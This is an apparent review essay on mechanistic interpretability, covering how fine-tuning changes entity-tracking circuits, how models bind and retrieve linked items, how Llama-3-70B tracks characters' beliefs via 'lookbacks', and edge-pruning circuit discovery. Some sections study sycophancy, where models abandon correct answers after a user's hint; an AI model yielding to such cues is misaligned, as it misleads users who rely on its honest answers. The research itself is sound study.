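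Patching the value fetchers' outputs from Goat into Llama shows that those outputs carry the gain from fine-tuning, but not that the value fetchers caused it. These heads write the answer directly to the output, and what they write depends on everything that happened earlier in the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning had improved only the position transmitters, Goat's value fetchers would still attend to the right object more often, and their outputs would carry that improvement into Llama even if their own weights had not changed. The result for the transmitters suggests that at least some of the gain arises before the value fetchers.

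Distinguishing these possibilities would require patching something narrower than a head's whole output, such as its attention pattern or its weights, and Prakash and colleagues report neither experiment.

### Does fine-tuning only enhance what is there?

Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning enhances an existing mechanism rather than replacing it. They acknowledge that they studied only one task and three models fine-tuned from the same base model. They also left every MLP intact in every test. The Llama circuit therefore uses Goat's MLPs when it scores 73% in Goat, and some of the improvement credited to the heads may come from those MLPs. Their circuit shows how information moves between tokens but little about how MLPs transform it.

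The task also leaves out most of what people normally mean by tracking. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, tested models on short stories in which objects move from place to place. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, raised the accuracy of OLMo 2 models by up to 52 percentage points on questions about an object's final location. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities of right and wrong continuations, instruction tuning brought no improvement, and the smallest model's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. This fits the idea that fine-tuning makes an existing ability easier to use, although the researchers did not examine the models' internal workings.

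Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made a more direct challenge in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. They objected that earlier studies had chosen tasks the original model could already do, where one would expect fine-tuning to build on existing abilities. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on mathematics problems that it mostly got wrong. Its accuracy at adding and subtracting numbers up to 300 rose from 18 to 79% when they trained all its weights, and its accuracy at continuing number sequences rose from 16 to 92%.

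At several points during training, Wang, Hu and colleagues used gradients to estimate the importance of every connection and kept the top 5% as the circuit. Relative to their starting numbers, the connections changed two to three times as much as the components. The same pattern held in two other models, the larger of which has 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers therefore describe fine-tuning as reorganising the circuit, which differs from the account based on the box task.

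Part of that difference comes from how the researchers count. A component stays in the circuit as long as any one of its connections does, so a model can swap many connections without losing a component. But the changes in connections do seem to matter. When the researchers added trainable weights to the five layers whose connections had changed most, accuracy on the sequences was 92%, compared with 82% when they chose five layers at random.

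The two studies' findings may conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Prakash and colleagues compared groups of heads and the links between groups, without counting changes in individual connections. Wang, Hu and colleagues counted connections but did not work out what the circuit's components do, so a rewired circuit could still follow the same procedure.

Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, measured heads and connections together. They compared the original and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on prompts that contradict a known fact, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". The original models accepted the false statement 65 to 87% of the time, compared with 22 to 37% for the tuned models.

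The heads behind this choice hardly changed. For each model, the two versions share seven to nine of the ten heads that most favour the prompt, and seven to nine of the ten that most favour the remembered fact. The connections changed more, as Wang, Hu and colleagues would predict, and the two versions share only 28 to 38 of their top 50. But this change falls well short of a new circuit, and all three pairs share eight of their top ten connections.

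The heads also affect whether the models accept the false statement, both before and after tuning. Pandere and colleagues replaced the outputs of the five heads that most favour the prompt with their averages. Acceptance fell by 31 to 83 percentage points in the original models and by 10 to 34 in the tuned ones, which accepted the statement less often to begin with. Doing the same to random sets of five heads had almost no effect.

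*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence from models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. It examines how an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls a model's estimates towards it, and reports that original and instruction-tuned versions share many of their most important connections, but that the order of importance differs.

The effect on the circuit also depends on the kind of fine-tuning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it receives rewards for good ones. At the best score on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved 15.8 percentage points more of the original circuit. Supervised fine-tuning reorganised the circuit broadly and concentrated the new behaviour in a small set of heads, so "enhancement" describes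 its effect poorly, even if most of the old heads survive.

### Where the change happens

These comparisons show how much of a circuit survives, but not which part of the model makes the surviving heads behave differently. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) came closer to identifying that part in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They studied models that abandon a correct multiple-choice answer after a hint such as "I think the answer is B". In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, eight heads account for most of these changes. Resetting the heads' outputs to what they are without the hint restored the right answer in 69 to 92% of cases, compared with at most 8% for random sets of heads. The strongest heads in Llama and OLMo are the ones Sun and colleagues had found in their persuasion study.

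Original models already follow such hints when tested on plain text. In chat format, they rarely answer correctly in the first place, which makes them look less likely to follow hints than they are. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 general examples of an assistant answering requests, none containing a hint, was enough to make it follow hints in chat format at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Such light fine-tuning is very unlikely to have built the mechanism from nothing.

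Gupta and colleagues then copied weights rather than activations between the models, giving the fine-tuned model the original model's query and output weights for these heads. The fine-tuned model's tendency to follow hints barely changed, so the difference between the two models is not in those weights.

They also swapped attention patterns between the versions of each model from just before and just after the final round of reinforcement learning, which had made the models more suggestible. Swapping the patterns in the six layers just below the heads that attend to the suggested letter moved each version 61 to 73% of the way to the other's level of suggestibility. This worked in both models tested, which have 7 and 8 billion parameters.

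In the 8-billion-parameter model, some of the random sets of layers used as controls moved the behaviour just as far, and the result failed a rule that the researchers had set in advance. These sets all included layer 17, which contains another important head. In a second round that excluded this layer and the others already implicated, all 20 random sets in each model moved the behaviour less than 30% of the way. The middle layers clearly matter, but the two stages also differ elsewhere.

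*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) adds that fine-tuning can affect some parts of a circuit more than others. It left the heads that retrieve the answer almost unchanged but strengthened the heads that carry the user's stated opinion. Among the latter, the ten that were strongest after fine-tuning had their average effect rise from 0.051 to 0.116. Selecting heads this way exaggerates the increase, which was about a third across all the heads of this kind.

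These results make it more plausible that Goat's value fetchers improved on the box task mainly because they receive better queries. One could test this by putting only Goat's attention patterns into Llama, and then only the weights of Goat's value fetchers.

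## How later models retrieve linked items when position is not enough

The heads that fetch the object in Llama-7B seem to receive its position in the list, but patching that information gave the expected answer in well under half of cases. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (October 2025), Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger tested how much position can explain this kind of retrieval in newer models. Their work builds on the earlier question of how a model records that two words in a prompt belong together.

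### Matching vectors for linked words

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied this mainly in LLaMA 30B. In their main task, the prompt places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. The model has to link, or bind, Bob to Thailand using only the prompt. They proposed that it adds matching tags to the activations of the two words:

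activations at "Bob" = vector for "Bob" + name tag 2

activations at "Thailand" = vector for "Thailand" + country tag 2

Asked about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his. Feng and Steinhardt call the tags binding ID vectors.

The researchers could not observe a tag directly, so they estimated the difference between two tags. They averaged the activations at the second country over 500 prompts and subtracted the average at the first, so that the identities of the countries cancelled out. Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should swap their tags. The swap lowered accuracy from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now paired each person with the other country. Swapping the tags on the names had the same effect, and swapping both the country and name tags restored accuracy to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length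 had almost no effect.

The swaps worked better in larger models of the LLaMA and Pythia families, and tags from one task often worked in another. With three people in the prompt, where chance is 33%, the model scored 88% using tags estimated from the same task and 80% using tags from prompts about favourite foods. In Tulu-13B, a fine-tuned LLaMA model, multiple-choice questions were an exception, because the last tokens of each option carried the link to its letter directly, without a separate tag. This link resembles the code that Sun and colleagues later found at the line break after each option.

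*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that the tags mainly encode order, so the first pair gets one tag and the second pair another. This agrees with the Llama-7B results. The tags do not record a token's position in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position encoding so that two names or two countries appeared to have swapped places, the answers hardly changed. Their lists had only two or three pairs, though, too few to show whether order stays reliable in a long list.

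### Three ways to find the same word

Gur-Arieh and colleagues defined three causal models, each with one variable. The positional model stores the number of the group that contains the queried word, then answers from the group with that number. The lexical model stores the queried word and answers from the group that contains it. The reflexive model stores a pointer to the answer word and follows it to that word in the list.

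Suppose a prompt pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. All three models answer "tea". To tell them apart, the researchers used a counterfactual prompt that pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves. All three models answer "pie". Their answers differ only when the variable from the counterfactual prompt replaces the one in the original prompt.

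| Causal model | Variable in the original | Variable in the counterfactual | Answer to the original after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | Group 4 | Group 2 | jam |
| Lexical | "Tim" | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | Pointer to "tea" | Pointer to "pie" | pie |

If the patch has no effect, the network still answers "tea".

The indirect route in the reflexive account solves a problem caused by word order. In "Tim loves tea", the answer to "Who loves tea?" comes before the queried word. The residual stream at "Tim" contains nothing about tea, so the model can't find the name by searching for "tea" there. Under this account, attention copies a pointer from "Tim" to the "tea" that follows it, then to "tea" in the question, and then to the last token. The model then uses the pointer to attend back to "Tim" and retrieve the name.

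The patch could also produce "pie" by transferring a finished answer instead of a pointer. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the counterfactual answer a word that is not in the original prompt, such as "cod". The network would output "cod" if the patch carried a finished answer, but not if it carried a pointer, because the prompt contains no "cod" to retrieve. Patching at the last layer before retrieval did not produce the new word, but patching one layer later did. Since the later result shows that the network can output a word absent from its prompt, the earlier patch must have carried a pointer.

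### Position blurs in the middle of a long list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They tested all nine on a task about objects in boxes and another about musicians, their genres and their instruments. They also tested Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B on eight more tasks, on subjects from chemistry experiments to Python dictionaries. In each case, they patched the whole residual stream at the last token, just before retrieval.

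With 20 groups in the list, the positional mechanism determines the answer almost alone when it points to the first or last group. In the middle, it accounts for only about 20% of answers in Gemma 2 2B. Many of the answers that match none of the three mechanisms come from groups close to the one that position indicates, so the positional signal seems to be approximate. The other two mechanisms each pick out a single group, and they matter more in the middle of the list. Most of their effect comes from the reflexive mechanism when the answer is the first word in its group, and from the lexical mechanism when it is the last. Both contribute when the answer is in between. The pattern is similar in all nine models.

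The middle becomes less reliable as the list grows from three groups to 20. Longer lists also contain more text, so the researchers padded the shorter ones with irrelevant sentences to match the length of the longest. The results changed little, which means the number of items matters more than the number of tokens. Linear probes suggest an explanation, since they easily distinguish the first and last groups from the rest but confuse the middle ones, especially in long lists.

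These percentages apply when the mechanisms conflict. On an ordinary prompt, all three point to the same word. When the researchers made the positional mechanism point to the same word as the reflexive or lexical one, Gemma 2 2B consistently chose that word. Imprecise position information therefore needn't cause a wrong answer, and the 20% figure doesn't mean that position contributes to only 20% of ordinary answers.

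### Combining the mechanisms in one formula

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three causal models by giving each group i in the list a score:

score(i) = w_P · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_L(l) · [i = l] + w_R(r) · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on p, whose width σ(p) depends on p's place in the list. The square brackets equal 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. The positional mechanism therefore raises the scores of p and the groups near it, while each of the other two raises the score of one group. The w terms are weights, and those for the lexical and reflexive mechanisms can vary with place in the list.

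To fit the formula, the researchers ran 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r in a 20-group list and averaged the network's output probabilities for each combination. They used 70% of these averages for fitting and half of the rest for the final test. They measured agreement as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so 1 means identical distributions and 0 means no overlap. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B on the music task:

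| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer in the middle | Answer last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Blurred position alone | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Exact position alone | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

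Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise that the full formula scores 0.95, while what they call the prevailing view scores 0.44, which is worse than treating all groups as equally likely. This comparison understates how much position explains, because the prevailing view in this form puts all the probability on one group. Using position alone, but spreading the probability over neighbouring groups, already raises the score to between 0.69 and 0.84. Much of the improvement therefore comes from describing position better, and the rest comes from the lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

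The formula predicts averages over many prompts, which are smoother than individual answers, so a score of 0.95 doesn't mean it predicts 95% of answers correctly. It also works beyond this one case, scoring between 0.92 and 0.95 on a sports task and in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Longer and more varied text

Real documents rarely list 20 facts in a row, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues also put filler sentences between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total. In Gemma 2 2B, on the boxes task, the mix of mechanisms stayed much the same until the text was about ten times its original length. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and position gained some influence but became more blurred. At 10,000 tokens, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first group.

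Language models often miss information in the middle of a long text, a problem known as "lost in the middle". The researchers suggest that a weaker lexical mechanism and a noisier positional one might explain it. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it measures the network's response to conflicting patches rather than which questions it gets wrong.

Varying the wording mattered less. Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave essentially the same results when the researchers randomly mixed 12 phrasings, such as "ended up in" the box and "was left in" the box. Neither test comes very close to ordinary prose, because the researchers wrote filler with nothing to keep track of. A novel or a legal contract would introduce other people and objects throughout.

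### Models that rely less on position

All nine of these models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. Some newer models, called hybrids here, use different settings in different layers or leave RoPE out of some layers. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the test on 13 standard models and nine hybrids, with 20 groups in every list. Averaged over all tasks, position had the largest share of the three mechanisms in every standard model, while either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism had the largest share in every hybrid.

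| Model | Position encoding | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Standard | 46.0% | 8.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Standard | 24.1% | 23.1% | 17.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Hybrid | 20.9% | 19.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Hybrid | 21.2% | 26.9% | 29.3% |

The remaining patches either had no effect or produced an answer that none of the mechanisms predicts. The lead in Llama 3.1 8B is tiny, and the division between standard and hybrid models does not hold on every task.

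These models also differ in size and training data, so Enouen and Galhotra compared three small models that other researchers had trained alike except for their attention and position encoding. Removing RoPE from the layers that attend to the whole text, while keeping it in those that attend only to nearby tokens, reduced the positional share on the boxes task from 17.6% to 10.0%. It also reduced probes' accuracy at identifying an item's place in the list from 95% to 83%. Limiting some layers to nearby tokens without removing any RoPE did not reduce the positional share.

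The hybrid was much better than the standard model at returning several requested items from a long text, scoring 85.7% against 35.0%. It was worse at choosing one item among similar labels, scoring 57.4% against 84.6% when four labels shared two of their four words. A shift from using position towards matching words would explain both results, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the third model also did worse than the standard one on similar labels, at 75.4%, without relying less on position.

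Training data can also change how much models rely on position. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), models trained only on text mainly used position, while those also trained on images mostly matched the content of the words.

### What this changes in the account of Llama-7B

The position test on Llama-7B could not detect the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, because their targets, "Box C" and "computer", were missing from the original prompt. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed these mechanisms' targets in a similar way, Gemma 2 2B fell back on position. The object test had the same gap, since its target, "cup", was also missing from the original prompt. Prakash and colleagues therefore showed that the heads carry information about position, but their tests could not support the stronger conclusion that Llama-7B mainly uses position.

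The most likely addition is a reflexive pointer, because their prompts put each object before its box. When Gemma 2 2B had to name an object that came before its box, blocking attention from the box label in the question to the same label in the list cut accuracy to 6%. Llama-7B has heads that also attend from the "F" in the question to the "F" in the list, and these heads could carry a pointer along with the position. Nobody has run the three-way test on Llama-7B. It is an early model with standard RoPE, so if it resembles the 13 models that Enouen and Galhotra tested, it may still rely more on position than on either alternative.

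Information takes the same route through the 72-head circuit whatever the pointer contains. Some heads bring a pointer to the last token, and others use it to fetch the object from the object's position, a pattern that later work on Llama-3-70B calls a lookback. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found a similar route in four Gemma and Llama models when the prompt says to swap the contents of two boxes. When they reach the question, the models seem to work out which box originally held the answer and fetch the object from where the prompt first mentioned it, rather than rewriting the whole list after the swap. In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 heads chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of heads.

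The resemblance is partly a result of the method, because Oh and Demberg used the roles from Llama-7B as a guide and searched for five groups of heads. But they selected the individual heads by their effects, and in Gemma 2 9B pruning removed every head in the fifth group.

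## How Llama-3-70B keeps track of what a character believes

The questions about boxes all concern facts stated in the prompt. Questions about what someone believes can be harder, because a character may have missed something that the reader knows. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what others think. In a classic test, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out of the room, and the person taking the test has to say where Sally will look for it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the strongest language models match people on many such tests, but that simple changes to the stories can make the models fail.

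Test scores alone can't show how a model reaches its answers. In a 2024 study described in the survey, Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on the attention heads of two models with 7 billion parameters. The probes could decode both what a character believed and what was true. This shows that the models represent the two separately, but not how they work out the belief or use it to answer a question.

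In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the whole procedure a model uses to track a character's beliefs. Four of them had worked on the box circuit in Llama-7B. Here they studied Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, a residual stream of 8,192 numbers and ten times as many parameters as Llama-7B.

### Bob, Carla and two drinks

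In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model should answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, and "unknown" when asked what he believes the cup contains, because nothing in the story suggests that he saw Carla fill it. A second version adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla can't observe his, so the correct answer for Bob's belief about the cup becomes "coffee".

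Every prompt starts with instructions that a character forms a belief only by acting or being able to watch someone else act, and that the model must answer "unknown" when the character has no belief about the container.

Prakash and colleagues wrote these stories themselves because interchange interventions need pairs of prompts that differ in one chosen respect, and changing one detail of an ordinary benchmark story often makes the rest incoherent. Their dataset, CausalToM, has four templates, three of which include statements about who can see whom. The researchers filled the templates from lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 states (the drinks in this example).

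Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95.7% of questions correctly without visibility statements and 99% with them. In a separate evaluation, over ten runs of 100 stories, it scored 95.2% and 92.3%, respectively. Only three of the 15 models in that evaluation scored above 80% on both versions: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 72% and 31%. Before intervening, the researchers removed the stories that the model got wrong.

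### How a lookback works

In a lookback, the model copies one piece of information to an earlier token and a later one. It uses the later copy, called the pointer, to find the earlier copy, called the address, and fetch the information stored with it, called the payload. An attention head at the later token turns the pointer into a query, which matches the key computed from the address, and the head's value vector then carries the payload to the later token.

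This arrangement suits a model that processes the story before the question. The question determines which drink is needed, so the model labels each one in advance. An induction head also matches a record left at an earlier token, but in that case the model doesn't make a second copy of the record where the retrieval happens.

In these stories, the model mostly copies information about order, which Prakash and colleagues call an ordering ID. The ID records whether a character, object or drink is the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and beer are first, and Carla, the cup and coffee are second. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model performs two lookbacks.

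The binding lookback links the character, the object and the drink. At "coffee", the model stores the ordering IDs "second character" and "second object" as an address and "second drink" as the payload. In the question, the model gives "Carla" and "cup" the same two ordering IDs and copies them to the last token, where they act as a pointer. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", so the model fetches "second drink".

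The answer lookback turns this ID into a word. The ID, "second drink", now serves as the pointer and matches a copy of itself at "coffee". This time the payload is the word itself. The model looks back to the same token twice, first for the drink's place in the story and then for its name.

If the question pairs Bob with the cup, the pointer combines "first character" with "second object" and matches neither address. This presumably leads the language model to answer "unknown", and in one test its answer did change from "unknown" to a drink when the researchers changed the character's ordering ID to the other one. But the causal model, which Prakash and colleagues wrote as a short program, doesn't include the case where a pointer has no match, so it doesn't explain how the language model produces "unknown".

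### Testing the lookbacks layer by layer

For each step, the researchers took 80 pairs of stories and patched the residual stream at chosen tokens, one layer at a time. They scored the results by interchange intervention accuracy, as in the Alpaca study.

Their clearest test concerns the answer lookback. In the original story, Bob's beer comes first and Carla's coffee second, and the correct answer is "coffee". A second story reverses the order of the characters and their objects and uses new drinks, so Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. The question is the same, but the answer is now "tea". The researchers replaced the stream at the last token of the original prompt with the stream from the second story.

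If the residual stream already contains the word, the model should output "tea". If it contains only the pointer "first drink", the model should retrieve the first drink from the story in its own prompt and output "beer", which is not the correct answer to either prompt. The model output "beer" in nearly every case when the patch was between layers 34 and 52, and "tea" in nearly every case from layer 56 onwards. It must therefore retrieve the word between layers 52 and 56.

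Researchers tested the binding lookback with a second story that had the same two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the residual stream at "beer" in the original story with the stream at "beer" from the reversed one, and did the same for "coffee", so the words stayed the same and only the information about order changed. This switched the answer from "coffee" to "beer", most reliably between layers 33 and 38. Replacing the streams in early layers didn't switch the answer, because the stream there mostly represents the word itself.

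The ordering IDs come from the names and objects in the story. To locate them, the researchers swapped the streams at those words while keeping the streams at the drinks fixed, so that the pointer would change but the address wouldn't. The model then chose the other drink. When they let the streams at the drinks change too, the swap no longer reliably changed the model's choice. The causal model predicts this, because the pointer and address would change together and still match.

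| What the researchers tried to locate | Tokens patched | Layers where network and causal model agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering IDs of characters and objects | Names and objects in the story, with the drinks fixed | 20 to 34 |
| Address and payload of the binding lookback | The two drinks | 33 to 38 |
| Pointer of the answer lookback | Last token | 34 to 52 |
| Payload of the answer lookback | Last token | From 56 |
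| Information about who can see whom | Visibility sentences | 10 to 23 |
| Result of using that information | Question and answer prompt | After 31 |

Most of these tests replaced the whole stream at a token, but the information takes up little of it. A search for the smallest set of directions that would produce the same change found that 20 dimensions were enough for the answer pointer and 33 for the payload.

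The tests of the answer lookback are convincing because the patch produced an answer that couldn't be explained by simply copying over either story's answer. The main experiments also swapped whole streams, which largely avoids the worry about flexible searches that the Alpaca study raised. There is less evidence about which heads are responsible. Prakash and colleagues compared each head's weights with the directions they had found, and the closest matches were in later layers. This suggests where to look, but it doesn't test what those heads do, and the study doesn't list specific components like the 72 heads in Llama-7B.

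### When one character can see the other

The last two rows of the table concern a third lookback, which updates a belief when one character can watch another. Bob can't observe Carla in the original prompt, so the answer about the cup is "unknown", but he can in the other prompt. Patching the visibility sentences changed the answer from "unknown" to the right drink only between layers 10 and 23, and patching the question and everything after it worked only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch worked alone, but patching both together did.

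Prakash and colleagues interpret the gap as a lookback in progress. In their account, the model creates a visibility ID that encodes which character can see which, keeps one copy at the visibility sentence as the address, and sends another to the later tokens as the pointer. Changing only one copy creates a mismatch, so the model retrieves nothing useful.

This explanation is plausible, but the result also fits a simpler one, in which the model copies the information forward directly over several layers. Partway through, some of the information would have moved and some would not, so patching either place alone would be too little and patching both would be enough. The test that located the answer pointer is much more specific, because it predicted a particular wrong answer.

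It's also unclear what this lookback fetches. The researchers think it is the ordering ID of the character being watched, which the model could then use to find that character's drink. When they blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences, the intervention worked less well, even after the layers where character IDs form. The model evidently moves something important from the earlier text into that sentence, but this result doesn't show what.

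### Other models and a second dataset

Prakash and colleagues repeated the experiments on Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, again with 80 pairs for each test. They conclude that both models use the same mechanism. They didn't search for the small sets of directions in these models because of the compute required, so this result is more about the path the information takes than about how the models encode it.

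The researchers also tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on BigToM, an existing benchmark with more varied stories. In one story, the question is whether a character believes a container has oat milk or almond milk, and the answer is "almond milk", the second option. The researchers patched in the last token's residual stream from an unrelated story whose answer, "thrilling plot", was the first option. Patching between layers 33 and 51 changed the answer to "oat milk", the first option in the original story, and patching after layer 59 changed it to "thrilling plot". The two stories have almost nothing in common except the order of their options, so this is good evidence that the model uses order outside the restaurant template.

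The visibility experiments gave a similar pattern on BigToM, but its stories didn't allow all the tests. The directions that carry the answer pointer differ considerably between the two datasets. Llama seems to use the same procedure in both but represent the pointer differently, so a monitor trained to read the pointer in one kind of story might fail on another.

When Prakash and colleagues added a third character, object and drink, all three models could still answer if there were no visibility statements, but none could answer consistently if there were. The researchers repeated the patching only on the version without those statements, in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and again found the binding and answer lookbacks.

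Order is an unusually good guide here because there are only two drinks, one at each end of the list, where Gur-Arieh and colleagues found position most reliable. The answer test shows that the model relies more on order than on the words "Carla" and "cup" in these stories, because a model that retrieved by those words would have kept answering "coffee". The test can't establish this for longer stories.

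### How much of this is about belief

No character in the CausalToM stories holds a false belief. Each container is filled once, so a character either knows what is in it or has no belief about it. When Bob has filled the bottle himself, he believes it contains what it actually contains, so the binding and answer lookbacks could produce the right answer without representing belief. Handling the visibility statements requires more, but the prompt itself explains how seeing leads to believing. False beliefs appear only in the BigToM experiments, which are less complete.

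*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studied direct conflicts between belief and reality. A prompt states that Anna believes the cup is blue, but that it is really red, then asks either what colour Anna thinks it is or what colour it really is. The study used distributed alignment search, the method from the Alpaca study, on Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

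A small subspace at the token where the model answers controls the colour, whether the question is about belief or reality. In the main comparison, a subspace trained on one kind of question had 87 to 95% of its usual effect on the other kind. The subspace therefore seems to hold a colour without marking whose view it represents. (In one Qwen model, a probe at the colour word in the story could still tell perfectly whether it came from the belief or the reality, so the model does have that information elsewhere.)

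Other directions at the last token of the question select between the two views. Steele and colleagues copied these directions from a prompt about a different object in a different colour into the original question. Every time, the model switched its answer from the real colour to the one Anna believed it was, or the reverse, and it never gave the other prompt's colour. Removing the belief directions from OLMo 2 lowered accuracy on belief questions from 95.6% to zero, and removing the reality directions lowered accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2.2%. Removing random directions had almost no effect. This removal test, which the Alpaca study lacked, makes it much more likely that the models use these directions.

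When the prompt states what Anna believes, adding a statement about what she can see leaves the answer unchanged in 95 to 100% of cases. When the model has to infer an observer's belief from whom she saw painting the cup, changing whom she saw changes the answer about 99% of the time. In the untuned models, largely the same subspace controls both stated and inferred beliefs. Steele and colleagues conclude that a stated belief enters this subspace directly, while an inferred one enters through the visibility lookback.

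The difference between stated and inferred beliefs is well supported, but Steele and colleagues take the role of the lookback from Prakash and colleagues. They tested the effect of visibility by changing the text and did not locate that step inside the model. They also suggest that the directions that select a view may be close to a lookback's pointer, which needs a separate test too. Their prompts are nearly as short and uniform as the restaurant stories, and almost all the answers are colours.

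*A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, offers evidence that the procedure may not be specific to minds. It compares false beliefs with old photographs, which can also be out of date but don't involve anyone's point of view. The same attention heads mattered in both cases, and a separate group in later layers retrieved the answer. Sahin suggests that models reuse a general mechanism for detecting when a representation differs from reality.

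Pointers also appear in tasks unrelated to belief, such as the box tasks. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports one in a model that takes images as well as text. Patching the token just before the answer transferred the pointer in up to 79% of cases, and particular attention heads then used it to find the answer. A mechanism this general could help a model answer many questions about beliefs, but finding it doesn't show that the model can reason about minds in general.

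The mechanism also doesn't guarantee correct answers when stories are less regular. Steele and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tomer Ullman in which models failed after changes to a story that wouldn't change a person's answer. The forum post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reran a belief benchmark on newer models, using 174 of its 870 sets of questions, and found that they still did worse than people. One measure in that benchmark requires a model to answer every belief question about a scenario correctly. Prakash and colleagues left out the stories that Llama got wrong, so their experiments can't show whether the lookbacks break down on those stories or the model uses some other method.

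## How CodeLlama-13B evaluates true-or-false expressions

In June 2024, Bhaskar and colleagues ran an automated search on Meta's programming model CodeLlama-13B to find out whether it solves a problem the same way when given an instruction as when given solved examples. The search starts with the whole network and removes connections until only those that seem necessary for the task are left. It doesn't require researchers to propose a mechanism first, whereas Prakash and colleagues had to propose the lookback procedure before they could test it on Llama-3-70B.

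### Why automated search had stalled

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, the best-known earlier method. ACDC works backwards from the output and tests one connection at a time, replacing the connection's value with the one from a corrupted prompt. If this changes the model's output distribution by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection. In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

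On the Mary and John task, with 200 examples, ACDC took more than five hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. If each connection took the same amount of time, CodeLlama's 3.87 million connections would take 26 days. Each run of CodeLlama also needs roughly 100 times as much compute, so a realistic estimate is several years.

Gradient methods avoid this because, as *Query Circuits* (2025) notes, the number of runs they need doesn't grow with the number of connections. Edge attribution patching, one such method, finished in 21 seconds on the same 200 examples. But its circuit had a divergence of 3.47 from the full model, compared with 0.92 for ACDC's circuit and 0.69 for choosing at random between the two names. Edge attribution patching treats each connection's effect as linear and scores each connection as if all the others were still in place.

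### Pruning all the connections at once

Bhaskar and colleagues' method, edge pruning, leaves the model's weights unchanged and gives every connection a mask, a trainable number between 0 and 1. A mask of 1 keeps the connection and a mask of 0 removes it. The full model first runs on a corrupted prompt, and the software records what every component outputs. Then it runs the original prompt with each component receiving a mixture:

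input to component i = Σ_j [ z_ji · y_j + (1 − z_ji) · ỹ_j ]

The sum runs over the token vectors and every earlier component j. y_j is the output of j in the current run, ỹ_j is its output on the corrupted prompt, and z_ji is the mask on the connection from j to i. In a made-up example, one entry of j's output is 4 in the current run and 1 on the corrupted prompt. With a mask of 0.75, component i receives 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25 from j. With a mask of 0, it receives only the corrupted value from j, as in path patching.

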